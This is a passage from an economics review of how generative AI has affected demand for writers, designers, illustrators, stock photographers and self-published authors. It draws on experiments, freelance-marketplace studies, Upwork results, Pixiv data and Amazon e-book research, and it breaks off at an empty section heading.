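The researchers in these experiments fixed the amount of work in advance, so their results cannot show whether a 40 per cent time saving would reduce the need for writers by 40 per cent. Noy and Zhang paid every participant for two tasks, however quickly they finished. No client could respond to lower prices by ordering more press releases, or decide to write them without a professional.

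If writers passed a 40 per cent time saving on to clients in full, the elasticity formula gives a 23 per cent fall in their total hours at an elasticity of 0.5 and a 29 per cent rise at 1.5. The experiment measured the time saving but not the elasticity. Noy and Zhang suggest that demand for programming might grow enormously as it became cheaper, but are less sure about advertising.

The formula also assumes that clients still hire a writer, which is doubtful when the writer's editing doesn't raise the grade. Clients who do still hire may choose different people. Noy and Zhang ask whether a company would do best with one senior advertising manager directing ChatGPT or with ten juniors writing prompts and correcting the results. Their experiment could not answer this because every participant worked alone.

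Ju and Aral's results also leave open whether clients would use less human work. Since each person makes 50 per cent more advertisements, a client who needed a fixed number could get them with a third fewer hours of work. A client who wanted to try many versions might instead keep the same number of people and run more advertisements. But if the extra versions all resemble one another, they may not be worth paying for.

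### Speed or acceptable quality

None of these experiments let clients choose between early and late delivery, so none directly measures the value of speed. Noy and Zhang's experiment comes closest, though unintentionally. After the second task, they showed some participants in the ChatGPT group the answers they had submitted for the first task and let them use ChatGPT to improve those answers. ChatGPT could no longer save them time, but 19 per cent replaced their answer with ChatGPT's and another 17 per cent used it to edit theirs. On the second task, where ChatGPT could save time as well as improve the answer, 80 per cent used it. Speed probably explains part of that gap, though people may also be reluctant to reopen finished work.

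Quality mattered far more to readers than speed. The writers in Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment could take as long as they liked, and the judges never learned how long a passage had taken. Experts rejected most of the work of the ordinary models, which could produce a passage in seconds. Fine-tuning won the experts over by improving the writing, at a cost of about $78 per author.

The costs of the advertisements suggest why a client might also care more about quality than about the hours saved. Ju and Aral paid each participant $9, so an advertisement cost about $2.25 in wages with a human partner and $1.50 with an agent, a saving of 75 cents. Clicks on X cost an average of $7.53 each, and a typical advertisement drew about four, so the client spent roughly $29 on showing it. Professionals charge much more than $9, which would make the saving in wages larger, but at the wages paid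 here, a 3 per cent lower cost per click would have saved the client more than the faster work did.

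## Job postings and earnings on freelance marketplaces

The experiments with writers and designers fixed the amount of work in advance, but clients on a freelance marketplace decide how much to buy. Researchers can therefore use the site's records to check whether clients bought less work from freelancers once clients could use AI.

Any effect of generative AI should also appear early on freelance marketplaces. Employment statistics don't record a change until a company lays off its copywriter or leaves her post empty after she resigns, whereas a client who hires a freelancer for each blog post can stop the week he first tries ChatGPT. Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* makes a similar case for studying Upwork, where most projects are short, and warns that conventional employment statistics may miss the early adoption of AI. Marketplaces also date every posting, so researchers can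 compare the months before and after an AI tool's launch. The three main studies all use difference-in-differences.

### Freelancers' jobs and earnings on Upwork

For *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (2024), Hui, Reshef and Zhou collected the public work histories of about 80,000 Upwork freelancers from January 2022 to April 2023. Most used the site only occasionally. The average freelancer started a job every two or three months and earned about $200 a month.

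After ChatGPT's launch, monthly jobs fell by 2 per cent and monthly earnings by 5.2 per cent for freelancers who offered writing, proofreading or copy-editing, relative to freelancers in occupations that ChatGPT affected less. The standard errors were 0.4 and 1.6 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

A similar test of freelancers who sold design, image editing and art gave almost identical results, with jobs falling by 2.1 per cent and earnings by 5.2 per cent. Hui and colleagues dated the arrival of image generators to April 2022, so their "after" period includes several months when most clients could not yet use one. This probably makes the estimate too small. The early date also left only the first few months of 2022 for checking that designers and other freelancers had been following similar trends.

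The percentages are easy to misread because most freelancers start no jobs in a typical month. Economists usually measure percentage changes with logarithms, but zero has no logarithm, so Hui and colleagues used the inverse hyperbolic sine, a similar function that is defined at zero. A drop of 0.02 in this function means about 2 per cent fewer jobs for someone with many jobs a month, but it can mean a much larger percentage when nearly everyone has no job or one job. The earnings result also depends on the unit of money. Counting income in cents instead of dollars would have changed the 5.2 per cent to about 11 per cent.

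The paper also found that the chance of a writer starting any job in a given month fell by 1.2 percentage points, about a tenth of its earlier level. Writers who did find work started 4.7 per cent fewer jobs. Together, these figures give a better measure of the loss, a fall of roughly 14 per cent in the total number of jobs (0.9 × 0.953 ≈ 0.86). This is approximate because the writers who kept finding work may differ from those who did not.

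### Top-rated freelancers

Hui and colleagues found that freelancers of higher standing did not reliably lose less work to AI. This held for all six measures of standing they tested, including past earnings, hourly rate and Upwork's "Top Rated" badge. In Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2023), the first version of the paper, image freelancers with above-median past earnings lost a further 7 per cent of their jobs and 14 per cent of their income. Among writers, the extra losses were much smaller, at 1.2 per cent of jobs and 2.9 per cent of income, and the income figure could easily be due to chance.

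One possible reason is that stronger freelancers charged more and did not cut their prices much when cheap AI tools became available. Another is that weaker freelancers gained more from using AI themselves, as weaker writers did in Noy and Zhang's experiment.

Part of the result may be arithmetic, since an equal percentage loss takes more jobs from an illustrator who gets two a month than from one who gets one a year. The badges and hourly rates also date from April 2023, after the launches, and a freelancer might have lost her badge because she lost work. The evidence is therefore stronger that success gave no protection than that successful freelancers suffered most.

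Hui and colleagues could see only the profiles that existed in April 2023, so their data omit anyone who had given up and closed their account by then. If writers closed their accounts more often than other freelancers did, the true loss was larger than they estimated.

### Clients' postings on another platform

In *Who Is AI Replacing?*, Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2024) counted clients' job postings rather than following freelancers. They collected 1.39 million postings from July 2021 to July 2023 on a large, unnamed platform and used an algorithm to group them by the skills requested. The main analysis covers 1.22 million fixed-price jobs from about 540,000 clients in 61 countries. Its comparison group is data entry, video services and audio services.

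In the eight months after ChatGPT's launch, postings fell relative to that group by 30 per cent for writing, 21 per cent for software, app and web development, and 10 per cent for engineering, or 21 per cent for all three together. For image work, Demirci and colleagues measured the change from 20 July 2022, when DALL-E 2's beta began. Over the following year, postings fell by 18 per cent for graphic design and 16 per cent for 3D modelling, or about 17 per cent together. The combined fall had already reached 13 per cent before ChatGPT came out, so ChatGPT cannot have caused all of it.

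Readers can roughly reconstruct the writing estimate from the paper's averages, which give weekly postings per country in logarithms. A change of −0.07 means a fall of about 7 per cent, and −0.49 means a fall of about 39 per cent.

| Type of job | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT | Change | As a percentage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 2.23 | 1.74 | −0.49 | −39% |
| Data entry | 2.08 | 1.84 | −0.24 | −21% |
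| Video services | 1.26 | 1.19 | −0.07 | −7% |
| Audio services | 0.63 | 0.56 | −0.07 | −7% |

The three comparison types fell by an average of 0.13. Subtracting this from the fall in writing leaves 0.36, equivalent to the reported 30 per cent. The estimate would be 22 per cent with data entry as the only comparison and 34 per cent with video alone. The fall is large in each case, but its size depends a good deal on the comparison used.

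The evidence on images is weaker. Graphic design rose from 22.2 to 24.3 per cent of all postings after the image generators arrived, while writing fell from 10.0 to 7.9 per cent after ChatGPT. Some of the rise in design reflects the decline in writing and coding. But the comparison job types gained share too, and relative to their combined total, graphic design fell by only about 1 per cent, while writing fell by 29 per cent.

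The main estimate differs from these totals because it gives every country equal weight, regardless of how many postings came from it. Demirci and colleagues report that their results hold when they pool the countries, so the 17 per cent figure may still be right. But the evidence of a large early loss is stronger for writers than for designers.

### Higher pay in the jobs that remained

According to the published version of *Who Is AI Replacing?*, the remaining writing and coding jobs were more complex and better paid, and freelancers competed harder for them. The 2024 draft reports that, among clients who posted both before and after ChatGPT's release, maximum budgets rose by 5.7 per cent and bids per job by 8.6 per cent, relative to the comparison group. Complexity, measured by the number of skills in each posting, rose by only 0.5 per cent.

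The average budget of job postings can rise without any freelancer earning more. Suppose a client used to post nine product descriptions at £20 each and one brochure at £200, and now writes the descriptions with ChatGPT. His average budget rises from £38 to £200, but his total spending falls from £380 to £200. The brochure writer earns the same as before, and may now have to compete with the freelancers who used to write descriptions.

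### Why the estimates differ

Much of the gap between a 2 per cent fall in writers' jobs and a 30 per cent fall in writing postings disappears if the first figure is taken as roughly 14 per cent. Differences in what the researchers counted can explain some of the rest.

Postings can fall by more than hires do, because many postings never lead to a hire. Demirci and colleagues note that as few as a quarter of the postings in their data did. Suppose 1,000 postings normally produce 250 hires, and 300 of those postings disappear. If the missing postings came from casual clients who hired someone only one time in ten, freelancers would lose 30 jobs, or 12 per cent, while postings fell by 30 per cent. Neither study shows whether the missing clients were this casual, but people who were only half-inclined to hire seem the most likely to try a free chatbot first.

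The comparison groups also differ. Hui and colleagues compared writers with freelancers in all the less exposed occupations, probably including programmers. Demirci and colleagues treated programming as exposed and found that it shrank by about a fifth. Comparing writers with another group that is losing work makes the writers' loss look smaller, so Hui and colleagues regard their figures as a lower bound.

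Their data also stop five months after ChatGPT's launch, when the losses they found were still growing. The data of Demirci and colleagues run three months longer.

### Short contracts and the value of speed

If speed decides who gets the work, demand for urgent jobs should have fallen more than demand for equally simple and cheap jobs without a deadline. *Winners and losers of generative AI* (Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing this. The researchers sorted more than three million postings from January 2021 to September 2023 into 116 clusters of skills. With help from GPT-4o, they labelled 12 clusters substitutable, meaning that a non-expert with a chatbot could do the work about as well as a freelancer. Most of these involved writing or translation. They labelled 59 clusters complementary, because a chatbot would at least halve an expert's time but could not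 replace the expert, and the other 45 unaffected.

Postings for substitutable work fell by 24 per cent relative to unaffected work. Unaffected work grew by 17 per cent over the same period, so the actual number of substitutable postings fell by about 11 per cent. (The paper gives 7 per cent, but it gets this by adding the two percentages when it should combine them by multiplication.)

Clients on this platform state how long they expect a job to last. The next table shows the paper's estimates for substitutable work, converted to percentages, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

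| Expected length | Change relative to unaffected work | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 weeks | −25% | −37% to −11% |
| 3 to 9 weeks | −13% | −29% to +6% |
| 9 to 18 weeks | −11% | −23% to +2% |
| 18 to 52 weeks | −6% | −21% to +12% |

The loss is clear only for the shortest jobs, whose number fell by about 16 per cent. Longer jobs in the same trades held steady or grew slightly. However, the uncertainty intervals overlap, so the data do not firmly establish that short jobs declined more than long ones.

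Even a firm difference would be weak evidence about urgency, because none of the three studies recorded deadlines. A logo that takes two days to draw may be for a shop that opens in three months. Bottlenecks or price could also produce the same pattern.

The change in job postings varied by kind of writing. Postings for "About us" pages fell by 59 per cent, those for property descriptions and other real estate writing by 52 per cent, and those for blog writing by only 20 per cent. Postings for fiction, editing and explainer video scripts did not fall significantly. ChatGPT can draft any of these in seconds, so its speed cannot explain the differences.

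The same pattern appears in translation. Postings for Western European languages fell by 23 per cent, more than those for languages such as Arabic and Hebrew, and Teutloff and colleagues point out that language models perform better in Western languages. The pattern suggests that clients stopped hiring freelancers when AI output became good enough, although estimates for single clusters are noisy and the researchers advise readers to concentrate on the extremes.

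Experience gave freelancers no more protection here than on Upwork, as substitutable work fell by a similar amount whether clients wanted a novice, an intermediate or a veteran. Clients' average budgets did not change significantly, whereas Demirci and colleagues found higher pay. The number of applicants per job rose by about 22 per cent, almost entirely because about as many freelancers were competing for fewer jobs.

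### Freelancers who change what they sell

*Worker Repositioning and Technological Change* (Yiu, Seamans, Raj and Liu, 2026) found that freelancers more exposed to AI moved away from their old fields and bid for higher-value contracts, according to Chin and colleagues in their joint report for OpenAI and Upwork. Skills that were useful only in the old field limited how far they could move. For example, a medical copywriter might move into planning a hospital's publicity more easily than into animation.

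Designers seem to have divided in a similar way. Teutloff and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Lysyakov and Viswanathan of a site where designers compete for commissions. After image generators appeared, less capable designers left the site and more capable ones took on more complex tasks.

Hui and colleagues found that a strong record gave freelancers no protection from generative AI, whereas the Oxford researcher Fabian Stephany (2026), in *The more commodified your job, the more likely AI can do it*, argues that freelancers with complex expertise are adapting while those with commodified skills struggle. The difference between a freelancer's reputation and the kind of work she sells helps to reconcile these findings. A writer with hundreds of excellent reviews for product descriptions may win more of the remaining orders, but clients who can get descriptions from a chatbot no longer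 need to hire her.

Freelancers who switch occupations also complicate the measurements. Hui and colleagues took each freelancer's occupation from her profile in April 2023. A writer who had relabelled herself a video editor by then would count in the comparison group. If she was earning little while she built a new reputation, she would lower that group's earnings and make the damage to writers look smaller.

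### Postings and ChatGPT use up to 2026

The data in the three studies end in 2023. Chin and colleagues extend the record to mid-2026 by comparing the categories of work in Upwork's postings with those in a sample of over 36,000 ChatGPT conversations from January 2025 to June 2026. The sample excludes schoolwork. The table shows five creative categories, and its last two columns compare the first half of 2026 with the first half of 2025.

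| Category | Share of ChatGPT conversations | Share of Upwork postings, early 2026 | Share a year earlier | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content writing | 14.5% | 1.3% | 1.8% | −31% |
| Art and illustration | 5.9% | 1.1% | 1.2% | −11% |
| Graphic, editorial and presentation design | 2.3% | 10.5% | 10.6% | −1% |
| Web and mobile design | 0.2% | 5.2% | 5.8% | −12% |
| Video and animation | 1.0% | 10.0% | 8.6% | +16% |

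Content writing's share of the marketplace fell steeply between early 2023 and early 2025 and was still falling more than three years after ChatGPT's launch. Illustration's share fell more slowly, and graphic design's barely changed. Video and animation grew by about a third relative to the whole marketplace between early 2023 and late 2025.

The fact that a type of work makes up a large share of ChatGPT use does not prove that freelancers lost commissions for it, because many people who ask a chatbot for a poem or a portrait of their dog would never have paid anyone to make one. Web and mobile design also lost share, although people seldom use ChatGPT for it. Clients may have turned to other AI tools for that work, or demand may have fallen for an unrelated reason.

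Chin and colleagues checked the relationship across 63 categories by dividing each one's share of ChatGPT use in late 2025 by its share of Upwork postings in early 2023. In 43 categories, the result fit a simple substitution pattern, in which categories with relatively high ChatGPT use lost share on Upwork and those with relatively low use gained it. About half the categories would probably fit if ChatGPT use and changes in Upwork share were unrelated, so chance would not easily produce 43. Of the other 20, six gained share despite relatively high use, and 14 lost share despite relatively low use. The count weights all categories equally, regardless of size.

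The report also covers AI-related postings, in which clients ask for AI skills, require AI tools or want someone to improve AI output. Their fixed budgets were about 52 per cent higher than those of other postings in the same category and month, mostly because the projects were bigger. On hourly contracts, freelancers worked 41 per cent more hours in the first 90 days, but clients offered rates only about 1.5 per cent higher. Some of these projects combine AI-generated video with editing and motion graphics, so an animator might find a larger commission without earning much more per hour.

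Chin and colleagues summarise earlier research at Upwork that found growing demand for people to supervise and correct AI output as part of complex services. Simple jobs that involve doing one task with AI became more common but paid less. The separable-task theory and Molly Crabapple both predicted such small jobs.

Three of the report's six authors work for OpenAI and three for Upwork. OpenAI sells ChatGPT and Upwork earns fees from freelancers' work, so both companies would like clients to keep paying for the chatbot and for freelancers. The report is also descriptive, with no comparison group. The researchers could not link the ChatGPT users to the Upwork clients, so it does not show whether the people who stopped posting writing jobs were the ones who started using ChatGPT.

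### Upwork's total volume

Changes in share can hide a change in the total. The value of work passing through Upwork's site fell by about 10 per cent in a year, from $1.02 billion in the third quarter of 2025 (Quartr, *Upwork (UPWK) Q3 2025 earnings summary*, 2026) to $914 million in the third quarter of 2026 (Upwork, 2026). The average value of a contract rose by 9 per cent over the same period, which implies about 18 per cent fewer contracts.

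Upwork's chief executive, Hayden Brown, said in the company's second-quarter results (2026) that "lower-complexity work continues to shift toward automation". Work by freelancers with AI skills grew by 55 per cent, to $112 million in the third quarter. All other work must therefore have fallen by about 15 per cent, from roughly $948 million to $802 million. Some of this change may be relabelling, because a designer who adds an AI tool to her listed skills could move her existing income from one total to the other.

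These totals also include programming, accounting and other work, and AI may have reduced them without doing any of the work itself. Upwork says that people increasingly ask AI assistants for recommendations instead of using a search engine, which has disrupted one of the ways clients find the site. The company has also been concentrating on larger clients. The decline has not been continuous since ChatGPT's launch. In the third quarter of 2025, nearly three years after the launch, volume grew by 2 per cent and the company had 794,000 active clients (Upwork, 2025). By the second quarter of 2026 it had 763,000.

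Upwork announced a trial of Upwork Now with its third-quarter results. The service connects clients, or their AI agents, with freelancers who are online and can start immediately. If it records how quickly each client needed the work and how much they paid, it could eventually provide the data on urgency that the earlier studies lacked.

### Other reasons for the fall

Freelance sites benefited from the boom in remote work during the pandemic. Postings would have fallen when the boom ended even without AI, and if that drop was largest for writing jobs, the estimates of AI's effect would be too large. For example, small businesses that moved online in 2020 might have commissioned many web pages at once and then needed no more.

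The timing makes this an unlikely explanation for the whole fall. Exposed and unexposed work moved roughly in parallel before ChatGPT, and when Teutloff and colleagues repeated their analysis with a false launch date of May 2022, they found no effect. Exposed work also lost more than a fifth relative to the comparison group in both large studies of postings, although the comparison jobs became scarcer in the data of Demirci and colleagues, while Teutloff and colleagues found growth in unaffected work. The fall in Upwork's volume in 2026 has no comparison group, so the same argument cannot rule out other causes there.

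Marketplace data also don't include work that moves off the platform. A client who likes an illustrator may hire her directly next time to avoid the site's fees. Hui and colleagues cite evidence from 2017 that freelancers rarely use several platforms and that online and offline hiring seldom replace each other. That evidence predates generative AI and would need updating before anyone relied on it for 2026.

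ChatGPT may also have affected the comparison jobs that Demirci and colleagues used. Because it can tidy spreadsheets, it may have reduced postings for data entry, which would make the fall in writing postings look too small. Cheap scripts may have led clients to commission more videos, which would make the fall look too large, but leaving out video jobs lowers the estimate only from 30 to about 28 per cent.

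## Platforms where human and generated works compete for attention

People who post to a gallery site, a stock library or an online bookshop mostly work without a commission, unlike freelancers on a site such as Upwork. They compete for an audience with finished pieces, so AI's speed matters mainly because it lets one person publish far more. In *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, Kim, Jin and Lee (2026) studied Pixiv, the Japanese site for anime and manga art. Newcomers who made most of their illustrations with AI uploaded an average of 15.3 posts a month, while illustrators who had joined before the AI boom uploaded 1.6.

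People who worry about crowding out may mean that human creators will publish less, that they will earn less, or that audiences will have a worse selection. These outcomes need not happen together. For example, a novelist could write as many books as before but earn half as much from each, while her readers have more to choose from.

### Illustrators and comic artists on Pixiv

NovelAI released its image generator in October 2022, with prices starting at $10 a month. It was much better at anime than DALL-E 2 or Midjourney, and Pixiv posts tagged with NovelAI's name outnumber those tagged with either rival's by more than 30 to one. Pixiv requires creators to label AI posts, runs detection software and takes reports from users, who look for signs such as six-fingered characters. In November 2022, AI accounted for about 22 per cent of new illustration posts on the site but only 4 per cent of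 new comics.

Kim and colleagues used this contrast in a difference-in-differences analysis that compared illustrators with the less exposed comic artists. Their data cover 10.5 million posts between April 2021 and March 2023 by about 735,000 creators who were active before the launch. Uploads by the two groups moved together in the months before October 2022. Afterwards, illustrators' uploads fell by 10.1 per cent relative to those of comic artists, or about one picture fewer every six months for the average illustrator.

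Only 0.5 per cent of these illustrators used AI for most of their posts after the launch, and newcomers produced about 90 per cent of the site's AI work. The researchers could not detect artists who used a generator only for a first sketch, so more may have used AI than the figure suggests.

Uploads fell by 14.3 per cent among commercial illustrators, who mostly posted pictures with links to a site where they earned money, and by 9.4 per cent among other illustrators. This gap is only marginally significant, and part of it arises because commercial comic artists, in the comparison group, raised their uploads by about 12 per cent relative to other comic artists over the same months. The gap is clearer for pictures made without AI, where uploads fell by 16.7 and 10.5 per cent respectively.

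The most prolific 1 per cent of illustrators, who had posted at least 12 pictures a month, cut their uploads by about 15 per cent, while the least prolific half posted about 7 per cent more. Kim and colleagues suggest AI may have helped less experienced artists with sketches or details, but they call this speculative. Earlier studies of prominent artists and photographers found falls of 21 to 38 per cent, and the Pixiv results suggest those figures are too high for a typical creator.

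### Less attention for each picture

Viewers on Pixiv can bookmark a post to save it to their collection. Bookmarks don't directly earn artists money, but artists turn attention into income by selling subscriptions, accepting paid requests and advertising printed books. Pixiv records when each bookmark was made, which let researchers count new bookmarks each month.

After NovelAI's launch, the average illustration received 28 to 32 per cent fewer new bookmarks a month, relative to comics. AI illustrations were serious competition for human ones. Among the established creators in the sample, AI illustrations up to three months old drew 63 bookmarks a month, against 75 for human ones. Newcomers' AI illustrations may have drawn fewer bookmarks each, but there were far more of them.

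The fall in bookmarks may overstate what illustrators lost, because some viewers may have moved to comics. Based on the study's averages, illustrations receive about seven times as many bookmarks in total as comics do. If 3 per cent of illustration bookmarks moved to comics, comics would gain about 20 per cent, and illustrations would appear to have lost 19 per cent relative to comics.

Kim and colleagues also compared franchises, such as Pokémon and Naruto, whose characters many Pixiv artists draw. For each franchise, they divided the monthly number of AI illustrations by newcomers after the launch by the monthly number of all illustrations before it. The video game Genshin Impact had a high ratio, while the manga series Detective Conan had almost no AI pictures. According to the fitted trend, a ratio of 0.5 goes with about 45 per cent fewer bookmarks per picture and about 7 per cent fewer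 uploads than a ratio of zero. The link with bookmarks is very unlikely to be chance, but the one with uploads is weaker (p = 0.075).

This pattern suggests that competition caused some of the fall. Artists who stopped posting only to protest AI training would have as much reason to withhold drawings of Detective Conan as drawings of Genshin Impact characters.

Some illustrators changed what they drew or how they labelled it. Before the launch, tags that later became popular with AI users made up about 20 per cent of those used by the most exposed 15 per cent of illustrators. That share then fell by about two percentage points, while it rose slightly among other illustrators. Illustrators who worked on the most AI-heavy franchises also spread their work more widely, adding an average of 0.06 franchises a month relative to the others, or one for every 17 illustrators. Both changes are small,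 and an artist who drops a popular tag becomes harder to find.

### Why comics were less exposed

A comic character needs to keep the same hair, clothes and belongings from panel to panel. The NovelAI generator of 2022 started from random noise, so it could produce different details from the same prompt. Kim and colleagues asked it twice for the same character in a business suit playing a guitar. Either picture would work as a single illustration, but the guitar's strap and fittings differed, as did the shirt's colour and buttons. Someone making a 20-page comic would have had to correct such differences in nearly every panel.

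Newer tools have weakened this protection. *Who expands the human creative frontier with generative AI* (Zhou, Lee and Gu, 2025) describes add-ons that let artists control a picture's composition, start from an existing image, or train a generator on niche material. But OpenAI's newest image models are still weak at consistency, and Kawa had to retouch his picture book for days to make it consistent.

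*AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026) reports that comics also had the lowest share of detected AI among Amazon's 30 e-book categories from 2023 to 2025. The detector analyzes only text, however, so it would class a comic with human dialogue and generated pictures as human. Release counts are a better sign. The busiest month for new comics in 2025 had only 1.5 times as many releases as the busiest month in 2022, compared with 9.1 times as many for travel books. Comics probably still have some protection, though less than in 2022. If they lose it, researchers repeating the Pixiv study will need another comparison group.

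### Fewer posts or fewer works

An artist who posts less on one site may be publishing elsewhere. *Hiding From Generative AI* (Lin, 2024) studied DeviantArt, an online gallery that launched its own image generator, DreamUp, on 11 November 2022. DeviantArt initially included every artist's work in the training data by default. It reversed this after two days, but many artists remained angry.

Digital artists who did not use AI then cut their monthly posts by 21 per cent relative to makers of jewellery, dolls and other crafts. But among 1,467 artists who also used Instagram, the digital artists did not post less there. They seem to have made about as much work as before but withheld some finished pieces from a site they distrusted. Lin also found no evidence that AI art had drawn viewers' attention away from these artists, all of whom had had work featured in DeviantArt's daily showcase.

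The Pixiv study has the same weakness, because it does not track what artists posted on other sites. Its franchise results make it less likely that artists uploaded less purely in protest. But the 10.1 per cent fall is in uploads to Pixiv, and the number of pictures drawn may have fallen by less.

### Stock pictures at the same price

Stock-image marketplaces are a useful test of how generated images compete with human work, because generated images have no advantage there in delivery time or price. Goldberg and Lam (2025) studied one of the largest of these marketplaces in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*. Buyers pay a monthly subscription for a set number of images, and the site prices all images alike. Sellers receive 33 per cent of the net price each time someone licenses their work.

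In December 2022 the site began to accept AI images if sellers labelled them, but it still banned them from some parts of the market, such as pictures with brand names. The researchers compared the parts that admitted AI images with those that did not. Their sample contained more than 3.2 million images and 62,000 sellers, according to *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose* (Waikar, 2025), an article from Stanford's business school.

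A year later, Goldberg presented new estimates in the abstract of a talk, *Generative AI & Creative Goods* (2026). Most are larger than the first ones.

| Change after the site admitted AI images | May 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New images per month | +78% | +136% |
| New images made without AI | about −13% | −15% |
| Active sellers | +88% | +47% |
| Active sellers who did not use AI | −23% | −29% |
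| Total sales | +39% | +82% |
| Sales of images made without AI | Substantial fall | −28% |

Both versions show a larger market with fewer human-made pictures, but the revisions are large, which is a reason not to rely on any single percentage.

Suppose a part of the market used to sell 100 human-made pictures a month. On the newer estimates, it would now sell 182, of which 72 are human-made and 110 generated. About a quarter of the generated sales, 28, would have replaced sales of human-made pictures, and the other 82 would be additional. Buyers need not have spent 82 per cent more, because subscribers can download more images within an allowance they have already paid for.

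With uniform prices, a 28 per cent fall in sales means roughly 28 per cent less income from human-made pictures. The number of sellers who did not use AI fell by almost the same proportion, so average sales for those who remained hardly changed. Even so, each of them may have sold less, because the average would rise if the sellers who left had sold little. Some sellers counted as leaving may have switched to AI and kept earning.

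The human losses may also be overstated. Many sellers supply several parts of the market, and some may have moved their photographs to the parts that excluded AI. This would take pictures out of the exposed group and add them to the comparison group, widening the gap between the two.

The researchers predicted each image's quality from its features. In their newer estimates, quality rose by 10 per cent overall and by 2 per cent for pictures made without AI. Goldberg and Lam think the weakest sellers left. The evidence on variety is less settled. The 2025 version reported a rise of 28 to 35 per cent, but Goldberg now reports that AI images cluster heavily around similar characteristics, which may limit their value, and that human sellers have moved into niches.

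Buyers chose many generated pictures even though these were labeled as generated and saved them no time or money. This counts against the idea that buyers choose AI pictures only because they are in a hurry. The speed and low cost of producing the pictures still helped them sell, because sellers could add more to the library, making it more likely that one would suit a particular article.

### Three times as many e-books

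The number of new e-books on Amazon rose from about 100,000 a month before mid-2022 to more than 300,000 in late 2025, according to Reimers and Waldfogel. They ran 1,000-word previews of some 48,000 books through an AI detector. It found almost no AI text before 2023, but the share of new books with some AI text reached 30 per cent during 2023, 45 per cent during 2024 and over 60 per cent during 2025. These shares are close to those expected if AI accounted for all the growth in releases.

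Amazon disputes the tripling. It said its internal figures did not show such growth, but it would not share them, according to FlowingData's (2026) summary of a New York Times investigation. Publishers Weekly's *Book Output Topped 4 Million in 2025* (2026) reports that self-published books rose by 43.5 per cent between 2022 and 2025, and traditionally published ones by 10 per cent. Those figures come from registered book numbers (ISBNs), which many people who publish only on Amazon never obtain, so they probably miss much of the increase.

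Reimers and Waldfogel measured each book's popularity by the number of reader ratings it received, adjusted for how long it had been on sale. They call this measure quality, though it is closer to demand. Books with AI text were expected to receive about 61 per cent fewer ratings after six years than human-written books from the same category and month. Their star ratings were also about 0.2 lower. Average popularity therefore fell as AI's share of releases grew, although the number and popularity of human-written books stayed about the same.

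Books with AI text did worse than other books, mostly because of who uses AI. More than 40 per cent of the books by authors who first published after 2022 contained AI text, compared with about 10 per cent of those by returning authors. The returning authors who used AI most had been less successful before. Among books by the same author, those with AI text still did worse, but the gap was 35 to 40 per cent as large. It also narrowed between 2023 and 2025, probably because the models improved.

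In the eight subcategories that Reimers and Waldfogel tracked in full, authors whose first books predate ChatGPT published more books from 2024 onwards. A newer version of the paper, *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (2026), reports that these authors' output without AI was stable. This differs from the fall on Pixiv. Authors may take longer to react than people who post a drawing every few weeks, since many books published in 2024 were probably under way before AI novels became common. Authors could also keep publishing while earning less from each book.

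### Revenue per book

In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) combined daily Amazon sales records with AI detection on the full text of 14,419 self-published novels released between January 2023 and March 2026. Most were romance, fantasy, crime or science fiction. Books with more than a quarter AI-generated text made up 20 per cent of the titles and earned 11.3 per cent of the revenue within 90 days of release. Their share of all sales rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20 per cent in the second quarter of 2026.

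The number of titles selling at least one copy in a quarter grew 19.2-fold over the study period, while quarterly revenue grew 8.9-fold. Revenue per selling title therefore fell by about 54 per cent. But the sample contains only books released since January 2023, so every title was new at the start and most were old by the end. Older books usually sell less, so some of this fall would have happened without AI.

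A fairer comparison counts each book's sales only up to 90 days after release. Among books without AI text that made any sales, revenue per book was lower for 2025 releases than for 2023 releases in seven of eight genres, although it rose in 2024 before dropping. The exception was a group combining fantasy, supernatural fiction and horror, where revenue per book rose by 35 per cent. AI had reached that group latest and least, which fits the dilution theory, but fantasy may also have become more fashionable.

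Human books' lead over books with substantial AI text, measured in share of sales, was also 8.5 percentage points smaller in genres where more titles were available through Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's subscription service. Subscribers can borrow an unfamiliar book without paying extra, so trying a generated novel takes only their time.

This is better evidence of dilution than Judge Chhabria had in Kadrey, but it does not prove that AI caused the loss. Every genre received some AI books, so there is no unexposed group for comparison, and changes in fashion, prices or the number of human competitors could also have reduced revenue per book. The figures also cover individual books rather than authors' incomes. An author whose revenue per book fell by 20 per cent could earn the same total by writing five books instead of four.

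### Whether readers gained

More books can help readers even if the average book gets worse. If 1,000 novels come out one month and 2,000 the next, with the same mix of good and bad, the hundredth-best novel will be better in the second month. If the additional novels are somewhat worse, the hundredth-best will improve only if their number makes up for their lower quality.

Reimers and Waldfogel found no improvement among the 200 most popular new books in each category each month, but lower-ranked books were more popular than books at the same ranks had been before. Readers who buy only bestsellers would have noticed little difference, but someone who reads several mysteries a week would have found more passable ones.

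Reimers and Waldfogel estimated how much books with detected AI text add to consumer surplus, which is what books are worth to readers beyond the price they pay. They compared the surplus from all new books with the surplus from only those without detected AI text. The books with AI text raised it by 0.4 per cent in 2023, 3.3 per cent in 2024 and 7.2 per cent in 2025. With other assumptions about how closely books substitute for one another, the 2025 figure ranges from 3.2 to 9.8 per cent.

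Reimers and Waldfogel's estimate of the eventual gain has fallen since January 2026, when they put it at 25 to 50 per cent. NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026), which summarises a later version of their paper, gives about 5 to 10 per cent, and the most recent abstract says only that the gain was modest.

Their model also cannot show that readers lost, because it assumes they can compare all the books on offer without spending any time or money. Under that assumption, an extra book that nobody wants adds almost nothing to the surplus but never reduces it. In practice, a reader might spend ten minutes on the opening of a bad travel guide, or buy it and return it. Conversable Economist's *How Is AI Affecting the Quantity and Quality of New Books* (2026) similarly calls the wider choice a modest gain if readers can easily ignore the bad books.

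Labels would make that easier. Pixiv and the stock marketplace show viewers which pictures are AI-generated. Amazon requires authors to tell it when a book contains AI-generated material but does not tell readers, who have to rely on previews and star ratings. The calculation also assumes that human authors would have published the same books without AI. If lower revenue eventually drives some of them out, readers will lose books that the calculation treats as unaffected.

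### Artists who adopted AI

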